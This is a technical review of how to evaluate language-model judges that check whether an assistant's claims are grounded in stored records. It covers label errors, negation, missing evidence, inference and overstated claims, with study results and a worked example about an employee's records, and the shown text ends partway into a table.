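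Agreement between labellers gives some warning of this, but the raw percentage flatters them. If two people each labelled 6.7% of the claims ungrounded at random, they would agree on 87.6%. Cohen's kappa subtracts agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.60.

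Labellers still make mistakes after training. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators of long documents were about 77% accurate individually after two rounds of training, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong labels in 1,749 items from 14 fact-verification benchmarks. They ran four large models on every item, kept the items where a model disagreed with the label and gave a sound argument, and read those 344 by hand. They found that 117 items were mislabelled (6.7% of the total) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). In the first round, the two readers of each item agreed only 52.4% of the time. Some items depended on background knowledge, such as whether "Red Devils" and "United" mean the same football club, and others on rounding, such as whether 1,000 matches 1,000.3.

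After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth among nine judges. It had done best on the ambiguous items, where it matched the original labels more often than much larger models did. Part of the fall may come from the method, because Seo and colleagues reread only items where large models had disagreed with the label, so they did not correct errors that those models shared with the labellers.

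A similar problem affects *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), in which two of the paper's authors reviewed disputed labels in two collections of news summaries. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. But the reviewers saw the models' written reasons and none for the original label. The result is decent evidence that many labels were wrong, but the percentages are weak evidence of how many. A fairer review would hide who proposed each verdict.

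Automatic labels have their own errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the most common source of bad labels was the way people built the test. For example, a designer may plant an error in a text and mark the result "wrong" without reading it, even though the change made no difference. Other errors had passed unnoticed from an older benchmark into newer ones, and some items had no single best answer.

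### Items that differ in one respect

Even with perfect labels, a judge can do well for a bad reason. Supported claims tend to share more words with the records than ungrounded claims do, so a judge that only compared words would get many items right. Matched items expose such shortcuts. They come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as these two claims, checked against the record of Dana Ortiz's authority:

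- Dana Ortiz is authorised to approve refunds.
- Dana Ortiz is not authorised to approve refunds.

Each test pair contains one claim that the record confirms and one that it does not, and both share nearly all their words with the record. A judge that passes both claims in every pair is right on half the items, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both verdicts are right.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used pairs to measure how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that preserves the meaning, and how often it changes its verdict after an edit that makes a claim go further than its evidence. Neither figure means much alone, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while one that changed its verdict after every edit would have those scores reversed.

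Seven judges graded the sentences. The researchers set each judge's cut-off so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it on 31.9% of the other edits. The examples in the table are illustrations, and the figures are averages over the seven judges.

| Edit | Example | Verdict changed |
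|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantity word | "some staff" becomes "all staff" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | "in sales" becomes "in sales and support" | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | "during the trial" disappears | 37.9% |
| One event restated as a standing fact | "arrived late" becomes "arrives late" | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "Porto staff" becomes "staff in Portugal" | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | "improved" becomes "greatly improved" | 23.5% |
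| Hedge removed | "may have moved" becomes "moved" | 21.0% |
| Harmless edit | The same facts in another order or format | 5.5% |

Judges were worst at noticing when a hedge was missing, which is also how a colleague's guess gets stored as a fact. Of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict on 56% of the edits that mattered, while Llama 4 Scout did so on 9%. Most of the seven were small or cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. A judge may also notice a change but give the same verdict because its scale is too coarse to show the difference.

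Chen and colleagues checked their labels in a way worth copying. Three people read all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and any two of them agreed 85% of the time. An edit counted only if most of them saw the intended effect, which removed 19 of the 45 edits meant to turn one event into a standing fact. The check also exposed a mistake in the edits meant to be harmless, where the model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that the evidence doesn't contain.

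The other way to build a pair is to keep the claim and change the records. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked a judge for a verdict and the sentences that support it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. A judge that relies on the evidence should then answer that there isn't enough information. Existing models often kept their verdict and either cited another sentence that did not support it or cited nothing. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence they are given.

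Some of those unchanged verdicts may have been right, because a document can support a claim in more than one place. The problem should also be smaller for a store of private facts, since no model learned about Dana Ortiz in training. Still, a judge tested on famous people and places may get its score by recalling facts from training instead of checking the evidence. Training judges on pairs with and without the evidence made them rely on it more.

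Matched items can also correct for a judge that tends to flag answers whether or not they contain errors. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges detect that a document clause has been replaced, and subtracts the false alarms on matched correct answers from the errors caught.

### Was it the search or the judge?

In use, a judge sees only the records that a search program finds. When the system gets a claim wrong, the operator needs to know whether the evidence was missing or the judge misread it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced 293 claims from three benchmarks through the whole system, with a small Qwen model as judge. They first used tiny stores that held little besides the right evidence. With these, a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence, yet the system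 still got 78 of the 293 wrong.

In 34 cases the final answer was "not enough information" although the correct answer was "supported" or "refuted". The judge had been given complete evidence in 33 of them. In 15 of the 33, the judge itself answered "not enough information". In the other 18, it answered "supported" or "refuted", but programmed rules overrode it. The rules replace a verdict with "not enough information" when the rest of the judge's reply doesn't back it up. They overrode 24 verdicts across all 293 claims.

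| Rule | Overrides | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge must have marked a passage that agrees with its verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A claim about what someone said needs evidence of who said it and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| A verdict of conflicting evidence needs passages on both sides, and the reverse | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

"Harmful" means that the override replaced a correct verdict, and "neutral" means that the verdict was wrong both before and after. The second rule did the most damage, partly because it looked for reporting verbs. It matched the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" and so treated the sentence as a claim about what somebody had stated.

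This scoring understates how useful the first rule is for a release gate. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the sentence stating that the holiday honours them and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but gave the verdict "supported". The rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which the scoring counts as neutral because both verdicts are wrong and the correct label was "refuted". But under the closed-world rule, a gate would have released the claim before the change and blocked it afterwards. The same happened with four other claims.

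The value of such rules depends on the judge. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical evidence, one judge got four more verdicts right with the rules and another got fifteen fewer. Verdicts can also vary between runs. Even with randomness switched off, one judge gave different verdicts on 20 of 293 claims when run twice on identical requests. A single test may therefore not show whether a difference of a few points between two judges is real.

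Pavlíček and colleagues then replaced the tiny stores with full collections, including all of Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss. On the Wikipedia claims, missing evidence explains little of the drop, because the system did about as well as before on claims that had evidence. But on the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", its correct answers fell from 49 to 14. The tiny stores had often held nothing on the subject, so the judge had answered "not enough information". When it was given related pages, it usually answered "supported" or "refuted". Some of those answers may be right, if Wikipedia contains evidence that the labellers missed. Even so, operators would do better to test the judge with the whole store, because a small one may never return a record that is relevant but insufficient.

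## Do judges handle negation and missing information correctly?

Record 3, which states that Dana Ortiz is not authorised to approve refunds, is the only negative record in the store. The assistant will make other negative claims, because the answer to many users' questions is no. A judge can misjudge such a claim by overlooking the negation, or by treating the absence of a record as evidence.

### Four kinds of negative claim

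| Case | Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim denies a record | Ortiz did not transfer to Porto | Record 2 reports the transfer | Contradicted |
| A negative record backs the claim | Ortiz may not approve refunds | Record 3 | Supported |
| Only silence backs the claim | Ortiz has no budget role | No record mentions budgets | Not established |
| The scope of the negation matters | None of the Lisbon staff completed fire training | An extra record: "Not all of the Lisbon staff completed fire training" | Not established |

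Scope is the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats finding the negation word and working out its scope as separate skills. "Not all of the staff completed the training" means that at least one person missed it, while "none of the staff completed it" means that everyone missed it. Under record 4, everyone in Porto completed the training. This contradicts both "not all" and "none", so a judge that confused the two would still get the right verdict. The last row therefore needs an extra record.

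The definitions of the verdicts also determine what happens when a claim $c$ is negated as a whole. The negation $\neg c$ is true in exactly the worlds where $c$ is false, so for a consistent store

$$c \text{ supported} \iff \neg c \text{ contradicted} \qquad\qquad c \text{ not established} \iff \neg c \text{ not established}$$

An operator can find errors without human labels by comparing a judge's verdicts on a claim and its negation. If a judge labels "Ortiz has a budget role" as contradicted and "Ortiz has no budget role" as not established, at least one verdict is wrong.

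### When does silence support a "no"?

Ortiz's absence from a complete list of the company's budget holders would show that she has no budget role. If the list covered only the Lisbon office, she might still hold a budget in Porto. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) defines the condition in terms of coverage. Let $S(q)$ be everything the question is about and $S(E)$ everything the evidence is meant to cover. If the evidence doesn't mention the thing asked about, the answer is "no" only when the evidence is complete for $S(E)$ and $S(q) \subseteq S(E)$. Otherwise it is "unknown".

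They tested three models on 2,500 pairs of items. Both items in a pair had the same question and facts, but only one had evidence that was complete for the question. The other had evidence that was partial, or complete only for something narrower. The table gives percentages for a basic prompt and for one that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning. A wrong "no" is a "no" where the correct answer was "unknown".

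| Model | Wrong "no", basic | Wrong "no", rule and reasoning | Both items right, basic | Both items right, rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2 | 27.9 | 42.8 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8 | 12.4 | 47.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0 | 24.8 | 23.2 | 70.9 |

The better prompt worked mainly when the evidence included an explicit statement of whether it was complete. With such a statement, the models got 95% to 100% of the pairs of complete and partial evidence right. When they had to infer completeness from the kind of source, they got only 6% to 15% right, mostly because they treated partial sources as complete. The same error appeared with real conference proceedings. Given the better prompt and only some of the paper titles, Haiku wrongly answered "no" 72% of the time and Gemma 97%.

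This is a problem for a release gate because its judge receives only the top few search results, which are a partial list even when the store is complete. If a search for "budget" returns three records about other people, a judge may wrongly conclude that Ortiz has no budget role. A safer design would have code query the full list and give the judge a record that states what the list covers and whether it is complete.

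### Negation errors in earlier models

Researchers found problems with negation well before language models were commonly used as judges. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reviews work from 2020 showing that BERT, an early language model from Google, mostly ignored negation when filling in missing words. Another test from that year, NMoNLI, relied on the fact that negation can reverse an entailment. "She has no pet" entails "She has no dog", but "She has a pet" does not entail "She has a dog". A BERT model trained on SNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, got only 2.2% of the NMoNLI items right. This is much worse than guessing, as one would expect from a model that ignores the negation and so reverses nearly every answer.

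Models trained directly on such items score above 99%, so the general training data was a large part of the problem. But a high score on one pattern doesn't mean a model handles negation in general, because English also expresses negation with phrases such as "no longer" and with prefixes or suffixes, as in "unable" and "careless".

Tan and Blanco collected 214 such expressions and gave several models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence would contain one. They then tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation. Training on words like "unable" raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, from 54.1% to 68.0%. Training on single words like "not" raised it to 65.2%. Scope remained difficult, as the best version was right on both the original passage and a paraphrase in 66.0% of cases, but on both the original and a passage edited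 to change the scope in only 46.0%.

### Do recent models notice "not"?

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with questions from six benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images. The researchers inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question, which gave 105,048 examples. Each model answered the original and the negated question separately. For example, a model that answered "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" had failed to respond to the negation. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

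| Model | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of the open models to find out why. Negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened a favoured alternative of the same type, such as another city. If the weakening was too small, the model still gave the original answer. Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to shift further away from answers it was more confident in. On the five benchmarks not used for training, the share of answers that changed rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with little loss of general ability.

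These figures are a poor guide to how often a judge will miss a negation. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a typing error. The models also had to produce an answer, whereas a judge compares a claim with a record, and no model has a strong prior answer about Dana Ortiz. The results are still a reason to test judges on negation directly, because the models often ignored "not" even when they had learned the fact needed to answer correctly.

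### Negated claims put to a judge

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to what a gate does. They started with statements labelled faithful or hallucinated and had GPT-4o insert one "not" into each to reverse its label. After automatic checks and a reading of every example, they had 1,950 pairs. Four small open models judged both versions of each statement. Llama 3 8B's accuracy was lower on the negated versions, falling from 76.5% to 55.3% on answers to questions and from 78.3% to 45.0% on dialogue.

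The models tended to call negated statements hallucinated. Half of the 1,200 negated items from HaluEval, an existing benchmark, were faithful. Together, the four models flagged 82% of the hallucinated statements but accepted only 14% of the faithful ones. A gate with a judge like this would withhold most supported negative claims, possibly including the warning that Ortiz may not approve refunds.

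Some of those rejections may have been correct. If a text neither establishes nor contradicts a claim, adding "not" to the claim doesn't make it supported. The instructions to GPT-4o required the new statements to fit real-world facts and common sense, but a statement can do that without being supported by the text. A strict judge could therefore reject some items labelled faithful.

Larger models seem to do well when a claim directly contradicts its source. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find source sentences that contradict an answer through a negation, an opposite word or a changed fact. With seven examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached an $F_1$ of 89.5% and Qwen3-235B reached 91.3%. A small model trained for the task reached 95.2%. The scores don't separate negation from the other two kinds of change, but they suggest that judges handle direct contradiction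 better than missing information.

### Judges that avoid "not enough evidence"

A judge that handles negation correctly may still give a definite verdict when the evidence doesn't justify one. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested a panel of three judges on claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by people. The panel, deciding by majority vote, answered "supports" or "refutes" for 6 of the 35 claims labelled as lacking evidence. With so few claims, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 33%.

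The panel made the same kind of error on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence, which matters when a store's records disagree. Four newer judges made it on 21.3% to 48.0% of those claims, even though the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence had two sides, two of these judges recognised that it did in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

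Systems that also have to find the evidence do much worse. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on the classes for missing and conflicting evidence. In *Veri-R1* (2025), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recognised missing evidence less often than versions with 3 billion, and higher confidence went with lower accuracy for the missing-evidence label.

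When the records don't address a claim, a judge that wrongly answers "supports" lets the ungrounded claim through the gate. A wrong "refutes" blocks the claim but overstates how often the assistant contradicts its records. The judge prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore includes a firm rule, with three worked examples, that missing information means "insufficient", never "refuted".

### How a scoring rule can hide missing evidence

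The code around a judge can also cause errors of this kind. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared a small entailment model with three language models on 2,035 scientific claims. All four received the same five source sentences for each claim. The entailment model recognised only 5% of the claims labelled "not enough evidence", while the language models recognised 80% to 96%.

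The entailment model compared the claim with one sentence at a time and gave three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Code then weighted each sentence by its relevance $R_i$ and combined the results:

$$P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{ent}}}{\sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{ent}} + \sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{con}}} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{con}} = 1 - P_{\text{ent}}$$

The claim counted as supported if $P_{\text{ent}}$ was at least 0.52 and as contradicted if $P_{\text{con}}$ was at least 0.52, so "not enough evidence" was possible only when $P_{\text{ent}}$ fell between 0.48 and 0.52. The formula omits the neutral probability. If all five sentences are irrelevant and the model rates each one 97% neutral, 1.65% entailment and 1.35% contradiction, $P_{\text{ent}}$ is 0.55 and the system reports that the claim is supported.

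Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left out the neutral probability so that four irrelevant sentences couldn't outweigh one that supported the claim. They chose this rule and its threshold using 166 claims from the SciFact dataset. All of these claims were either supported or contradicted, so any answer of "not enough evidence" counted as an error, which favoured a rule that almost never gave that answer. But half the claims in the final test were labelled "not enough evidence", all of them from another dataset, CliniFact. One rejected rule required a single sentence to reach the threshold on its own, and it could have returned "not enough evidence" when all five sentences were neutral.

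On the SciFact claims in the final test, the entailment model was 74.3% accurate, about the same as the language models. The low recall is therefore evidence against this scoring rule and how it was chosen, not against entailment models in general. The system would still be a poor gate, because it labelled as supported 447 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence. Qwen3 8B, one of the language models, labelled 35 of the 1,025 as supported.

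Requiring the entailment model and a language model to agree did not solve the problem. With Mistral 7B, the share of "supported" verdicts that were correct rose from 75% to 82%. With Qwen3, that share stayed at 94%, while the share of supported claims that were recognised fell from 63% to 49%.

### Leaving negative claims out of the count

Some evaluations avoid the problem by not counting most negative claims. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of conversations based on documents, plants a flaw in one conversation in each pair, and tests whether judges find it. Another model first checks that the documents support everything else the assistant claims. Its prompt tells it not to extract negative claims unless the documents directly contradict them, on the grounds that absence can't be verified claim by claim. The 21 judges being ranked don't receive this instruction.

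The rule prevents false alarms about missing information, but it also lets unsupported negative claims pass. Suppose an assistant writes that Ortiz transferred to Porto in June 2026, may not approve refunds and has no budget role. Under this rule, the checker would extract only the transfer, and support precision would be 100%. Counting all three claims gives 67%, because the budget claim lacks support. The rule also removes the refund claim, which record 3 supports. An operator who measures ungrounded claims should keep negative claims in the count.

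### Showing people the contradicting evidence

When a gate sends a doubtful claim to a person, how it presents the evidence affects whether they notice a contradiction. Chu and colleagues showed 30 people answers beside their source documents and asked whether each sentence was fit to cite as it stood. Twenty of the 35 sentences had evidence both for and against them. Participants correctly rejected 27.9% of these when they saw only the documents, and 23.4% when the display highlighted supporting sentences. When it also highlighted contradicting sentences in another colour, they rejected 51.9%.

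The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, but supporting highlights clearly did not help much. An interface that shows only citations in favour of a claim may therefore give little protection. Even with correct highlights, people missed nearly half of the contradictions. Those highlights came from human annotations, so a system that relied on a model's highlights would probably do worse. Highlighting also can't help with the claim about Ortiz's budget role, because the store has no sentence to highlight.

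### A specimen test set for negation

A judge passes a row of this set only if both verdicts are right. A judge that ignores "not" fails the first row, and one that treats missing information as a denial fails the third. A judge that always answered "not established" would pass the third row and fail all the others. A full test would need many versions of each row, with different names and other negative expressions such as "never", "no longer" and "unable".

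| What the pair tests | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of a record | Record 2. Claim: Ortiz transferred to Porto in June 2026. **Supported** | Record 2. Claim: Ortiz did not transfer to Porto in June 2026. **Contradicted** |
| A negative record | Record 3. Claim: Ortiz lacks the authority to approve refunds. **Supported** | Record 3. Claim: Ortiz has the authority to approve refunds. **Contradicted** |
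| Silence | Records 1 to 4. Claim: Ortiz has a budget role. **Not established** | Records 1 to 4. Claim: Ortiz has no budget role. **Not established** |
| Completeness | A complete list of the company's budget holders, without Ortiz. Claim: Ortiz has no budget role. **Supported** | The same names, described as the top search results. Same claim. **Not established** |
| Coverage | The same complete list for the company. Claim: Ortiz has no budget role. **Supported** | The same names, described as a complete list for Lisbon only. Same claim. **Not established** |
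| "None" and "not all" | Record: None of the Lisbon staff completed fire training. Claim: the same sentence. **Supported** | Record: Not all of the Lisbon staff completed fire training. Same claim. **Not established** |
| Position of "not" | Record 3. Claim: Ortiz is not authorised to approve refunds. **Supported** | Record 3. Claim: Ortiz is authorised not to approve refunds. **Not established** |

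## Do judges accept claims that the records only appear to imply?

A judge that interprets every negation correctly can still accept claims the records don't establish, because a claim can go beyond the records without contradicting them. One example is the claim that Dana Ortiz's transfer came with a promotion. Her fire training is a harder case, because whether the records establish it depends on an assumption.

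### What follows, what is likely, and what the wording suggests

Records 2 and 4 entail the claim about fire training only if Ortiz was still on the Porto staff in October, which neither record shows. If 97% of transferred employees are still in their new office five months later, the claim is about 97% likely, but it doesn't follow from the records. It would follow if another record listed her among the Porto staff throughout October.

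The claim that she moved because of a promotion doesn't follow from the records on any ordinary reading. If 60% of the company's transfers came with promotions, there would be a 60% chance that she was promoted. The chance that she moved because of a promotion could be no higher, since she would have to have been promoted and the promotion would have to have caused the move. Even a record of a promotion on the day she moved wouldn't show that it was the cause.

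The assistant's wording can also suggest something it doesn't state. "Ortiz transferred to Porto in June 2026 and is not authorised to approve refunds" contains two supported claims, but a reader may conclude that she lost the authority because she transferred, which no record supports.

### Should a judge accept inferences?

Under a strict policy, a judge accepts only claims that restate a record. Under an inferential policy, the judge also accepts claims that follow from one or more records. The closed-world rule is compatible with the inferential policy because it requires only that the records entail each part of a claim, even if they don't state it.

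The best argument for the strict policy is that anyone can check a verdict by reading one record. An inference may rest on something nobody wrote down, such as the assumption that Ortiz stayed in Porto, and judges make more mistakes when they have to combine facts. The operator can still recover useful conclusions by having code derive them and save them as new records linked to the originals.

The best argument for the inferential policy is that some questions can't be answered from a single record. Under the strict policy, a manager who needs to know whether Ortiz has had fire training would get no answer, even if the staff list and the training record together supplied it. The strict policy is also less clear-cut than it sounds, since accepting a paraphrase already takes a small inference.

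The inferential policy seems better for most stores, provided the judge has to name the records and assumptions behind each verdict. The strict policy suits an operator for whom a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one, or whose judge is bad at assessing inferences.

### Checking only the most prominent part

Liu and colleagues, who set out the closed-world and open-world rules in *When Verification Fails*, argue that judges often use a shortcut instead of either rule. The judge checks the most prominent part of a claim and accepts the rest if the evidence supports that part. Consider the claim "Dana Ortiz, who has had no fire training since she arrived, moved to Porto on 1 June 2026." Record 2 supports the move, so a judge using the shortcut accepts the whole claim. But if she stayed in Porto, records 2 and 4 together contradict the part about training.

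Existing benchmarks rarely expose this shortcut because their false claims usually have the error in the most prominent part, such as a changed number or a reversed trend. Liu and colleagues therefore built false claims that get that part right. They started with true claims about clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini wrote a graph with three layers: five facts taken directly from the evidence, three statements each combining at least two of those facts, and three conclusions each combining at least two of the statements. The model then altered one statement or conclusion, kept the five facts unchanged, and wrote a false claim from the altered version.

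One trial, for example, accepted only Japanese women with HER2-positive breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim was that women with the same disease and tumour size could enrol regardless of their geographic or ethnic background. One of the researchers read all 685 generated claims and kept 583, discarding those that were ambiguous or accidentally true.

The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell from ordinary false claims to the new ones. The last column gives the share of supported chart claims that each model accepted.

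| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts | Supported chart claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 75.6% |
| o4-mini | 14.2 | 11.0 | 24.4 | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.4 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 11.7 | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 55.9% |

All eight commercial models in the study, including two not listed here, did worse on the new claims than on ordinary false ones in all three datasets. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the ordinary false claims about charts but only 60.6% of the new ones. GPT-5.4's drop in each dataset could be due to chance, since there were only about 200 claims of each kind, though it did worse in all three. The new claims were longer, but rewriting ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style did not make them harder to reject.

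A small drop doesn't prove that a model checks every part of a claim. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models rejected nearly half of the supported chart claims, so they may have caught more false claims partly by rejecting more claims of every kind. Liu and colleagues give this explanation for the Claude models.

### Why stricter prompts did not solve the problem

Liu and colleagues next gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five different prompts. The most lenient ones told the model to apply the open-world rule, and the strictest told it to apply the closed-world rule and list every part of the claim before checking each one. With stricter prompts, the model rejected more of the new false claims but also more of the supported claims. When they plotted the share of supported claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted, the five results lay along a single curve, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5's result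 with the ordinary prompt.

Suppose a judge in effect scores how well a claim fits the records and accepts any claim above a threshold. If it gives a valid claim 0.7 and a false one 0.8, no threshold accepts only the valid one. A stricter prompt raises the threshold without changing which claim scores higher. Training had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which learned to reject more claims but not to reason better about them.

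Giving the models only the five facts from the graph did not consistently improve accuracy, so finding the facts was probably not the main difficulty. Adding the statements that combined those facts raised accuracy somewhat. Adding the correct conclusions as well brought accuracy close to its ceiling on the clinical trials and tables, but on charts only back to its level without the graph.

A model that has the correct conclusion only needs to notice that the claim differs from it, so the near-ceiling results are less impressive than they look. They still suggest a practical design, in which code could match the October staff list with the training record before the judge compares the claim about Ortiz with the result.

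The trial for Japanese women complicates this diagnosis. A single sentence in the report limits who may enrol, so a judge could reject the false claim by checking it thoroughly, without combining any facts. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an error can come from incomplete checking or from failing to combine facts, and their accuracy figures don't separate the two.

### True statements in a misleading order

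Checking each part of a claim isn't enough if the parts are true but their arrangement is misleading. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of such cases. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts and had GPT-4o-mini split each one into events. An algorithm then shuffled the events, and the model retold them as a story in the new order. In one original summary, Mike's violence came before a breakup and Amy's outing with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

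Zheng and colleagues measured how well a method's scores separated true summaries from false ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the claim-by-claim method from *FActScore* reached 50.5%, while judging the whole summary at once reached 64.2%.

Their own method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events. It sorts the correct events by their order in the source and again by their order in the summary, then counts the pairs that are reversed. With $n$ events and $k$ reversed pairs, the order score is

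$$S_{EO} = 1 - \frac{k}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose the store confirms Ortiz's training in October 2026, and the assistant writes that she "joined the Lisbon office, completed fire training and then transferred to Porto". All three events are in the store, so each claim passes when checked separately. But one of the three pairs of events is in the wrong order, so the order score is 2/3. DoveScore multiplies this by the share of events that are correct and combines the result with a separate score for facts that don't depend on order.

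DoveScore reached 65.3%, far above FActScore but only about one point above the same model, GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole summary. On this evidence, neither approach is reliable enough to use as a gate, though newer models may do better.

The error about Ortiz can't be detected once the splitter drops the word "then". A splitter should therefore extract time order and cause as separate claims, much as Liu and Zhao included the links between facts when they audited stored memories. This would still miss links that the assistant only implies by putting two sentences side by side, so the gate would also need to check the answer as a whole.

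### Claims that are stronger than their evidence

Even a claim based on one record can overstate that record, and careful human writers make this mistake too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a check of its first draft against its cited sources. Of fifteen claims, four were broader than the evidence and one contradicted it.

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice when a claim overstates what its cited passage supports. Its benchmark, ForceBench, has 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but the passage supports only the weaker one. The table shows four of the pairs, paraphrased.

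| What changes | Claim the passage supports | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk to the child of up to 40% | Taking it results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–62 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | In children with prolonged seizures, one drug was not superior to another | The same was true of patients in general |
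| Number | Someone with Ebola typically infects about 1.5 to 2 other people | Someone with Ebola infects 2 other people |

Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored both claims in every pair. With an ordinary prompt to judge whether the passage supported the claim, they failed to score the weaker claim higher in 47.2% of cases. An instruction to check whether the claim was stronger than the evidence reduced this to 24.5%. A prompt to judge whether the passage "licenses the claim exactly as worded", without listing types of overstatement, worked equally well. With a prompt that listed irrelevant criteria, such as fluency, the failure rate was 50.9%, so the improvement seems to come from asking about strength rather than from adding detail to the prompt.

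These failure rates don't measure the share of overstated claims that a gate would release. Ties count as failures, so a judge that rejected both claims in a pair also failed. Wang and colleagues chose passages where a small change in wording would go beyond the evidence, so the benchmark doesn't measure how common such claims are in ordinary answers.

The improvement may be compatible with what Liu and colleagues found about stricter prompts. If a judge scores the weaker claim slightly higher but accepts both, raising its threshold to a point between the two scores makes it reject the stronger claim and still accept the weaker one, without making it any better at telling claims apart. A prompt may also help more on this task because the judge only has to compare the claim with a single passage, rather than combine several facts.

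Chen and colleagues found that judges noticed when a claim was too broad more often than when it was too forceful. In the experiment with edited sentences, judges changed their verdict on 38.3% of edits that made a claim cover more cases, but on only 26.2% of edits that made it more forceful, for instance by removing a hedge or a condition. All seven judges did better on the first kind, though for one the difference was negligible. An operator should therefore include many claims with missing hedges in a test.

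Judges can do much better with larger overstatements. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that write and check scientific papers. Its claim auditor flagged every planted overclaim in three repetitions, with two false alarms. The planted overclaims included extending a result from one dataset to two and reporting a comparison that nobody had run. These are probably easier to notice than a missing "may".

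### When partial support counts as support

An evaluator may count a claim as supported even when the judge detects an overstatement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how much this choice matters in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026). They gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and sections of medical guidelines, and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A language-model judge decided how much of each claim the quotations supported.

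| Model | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
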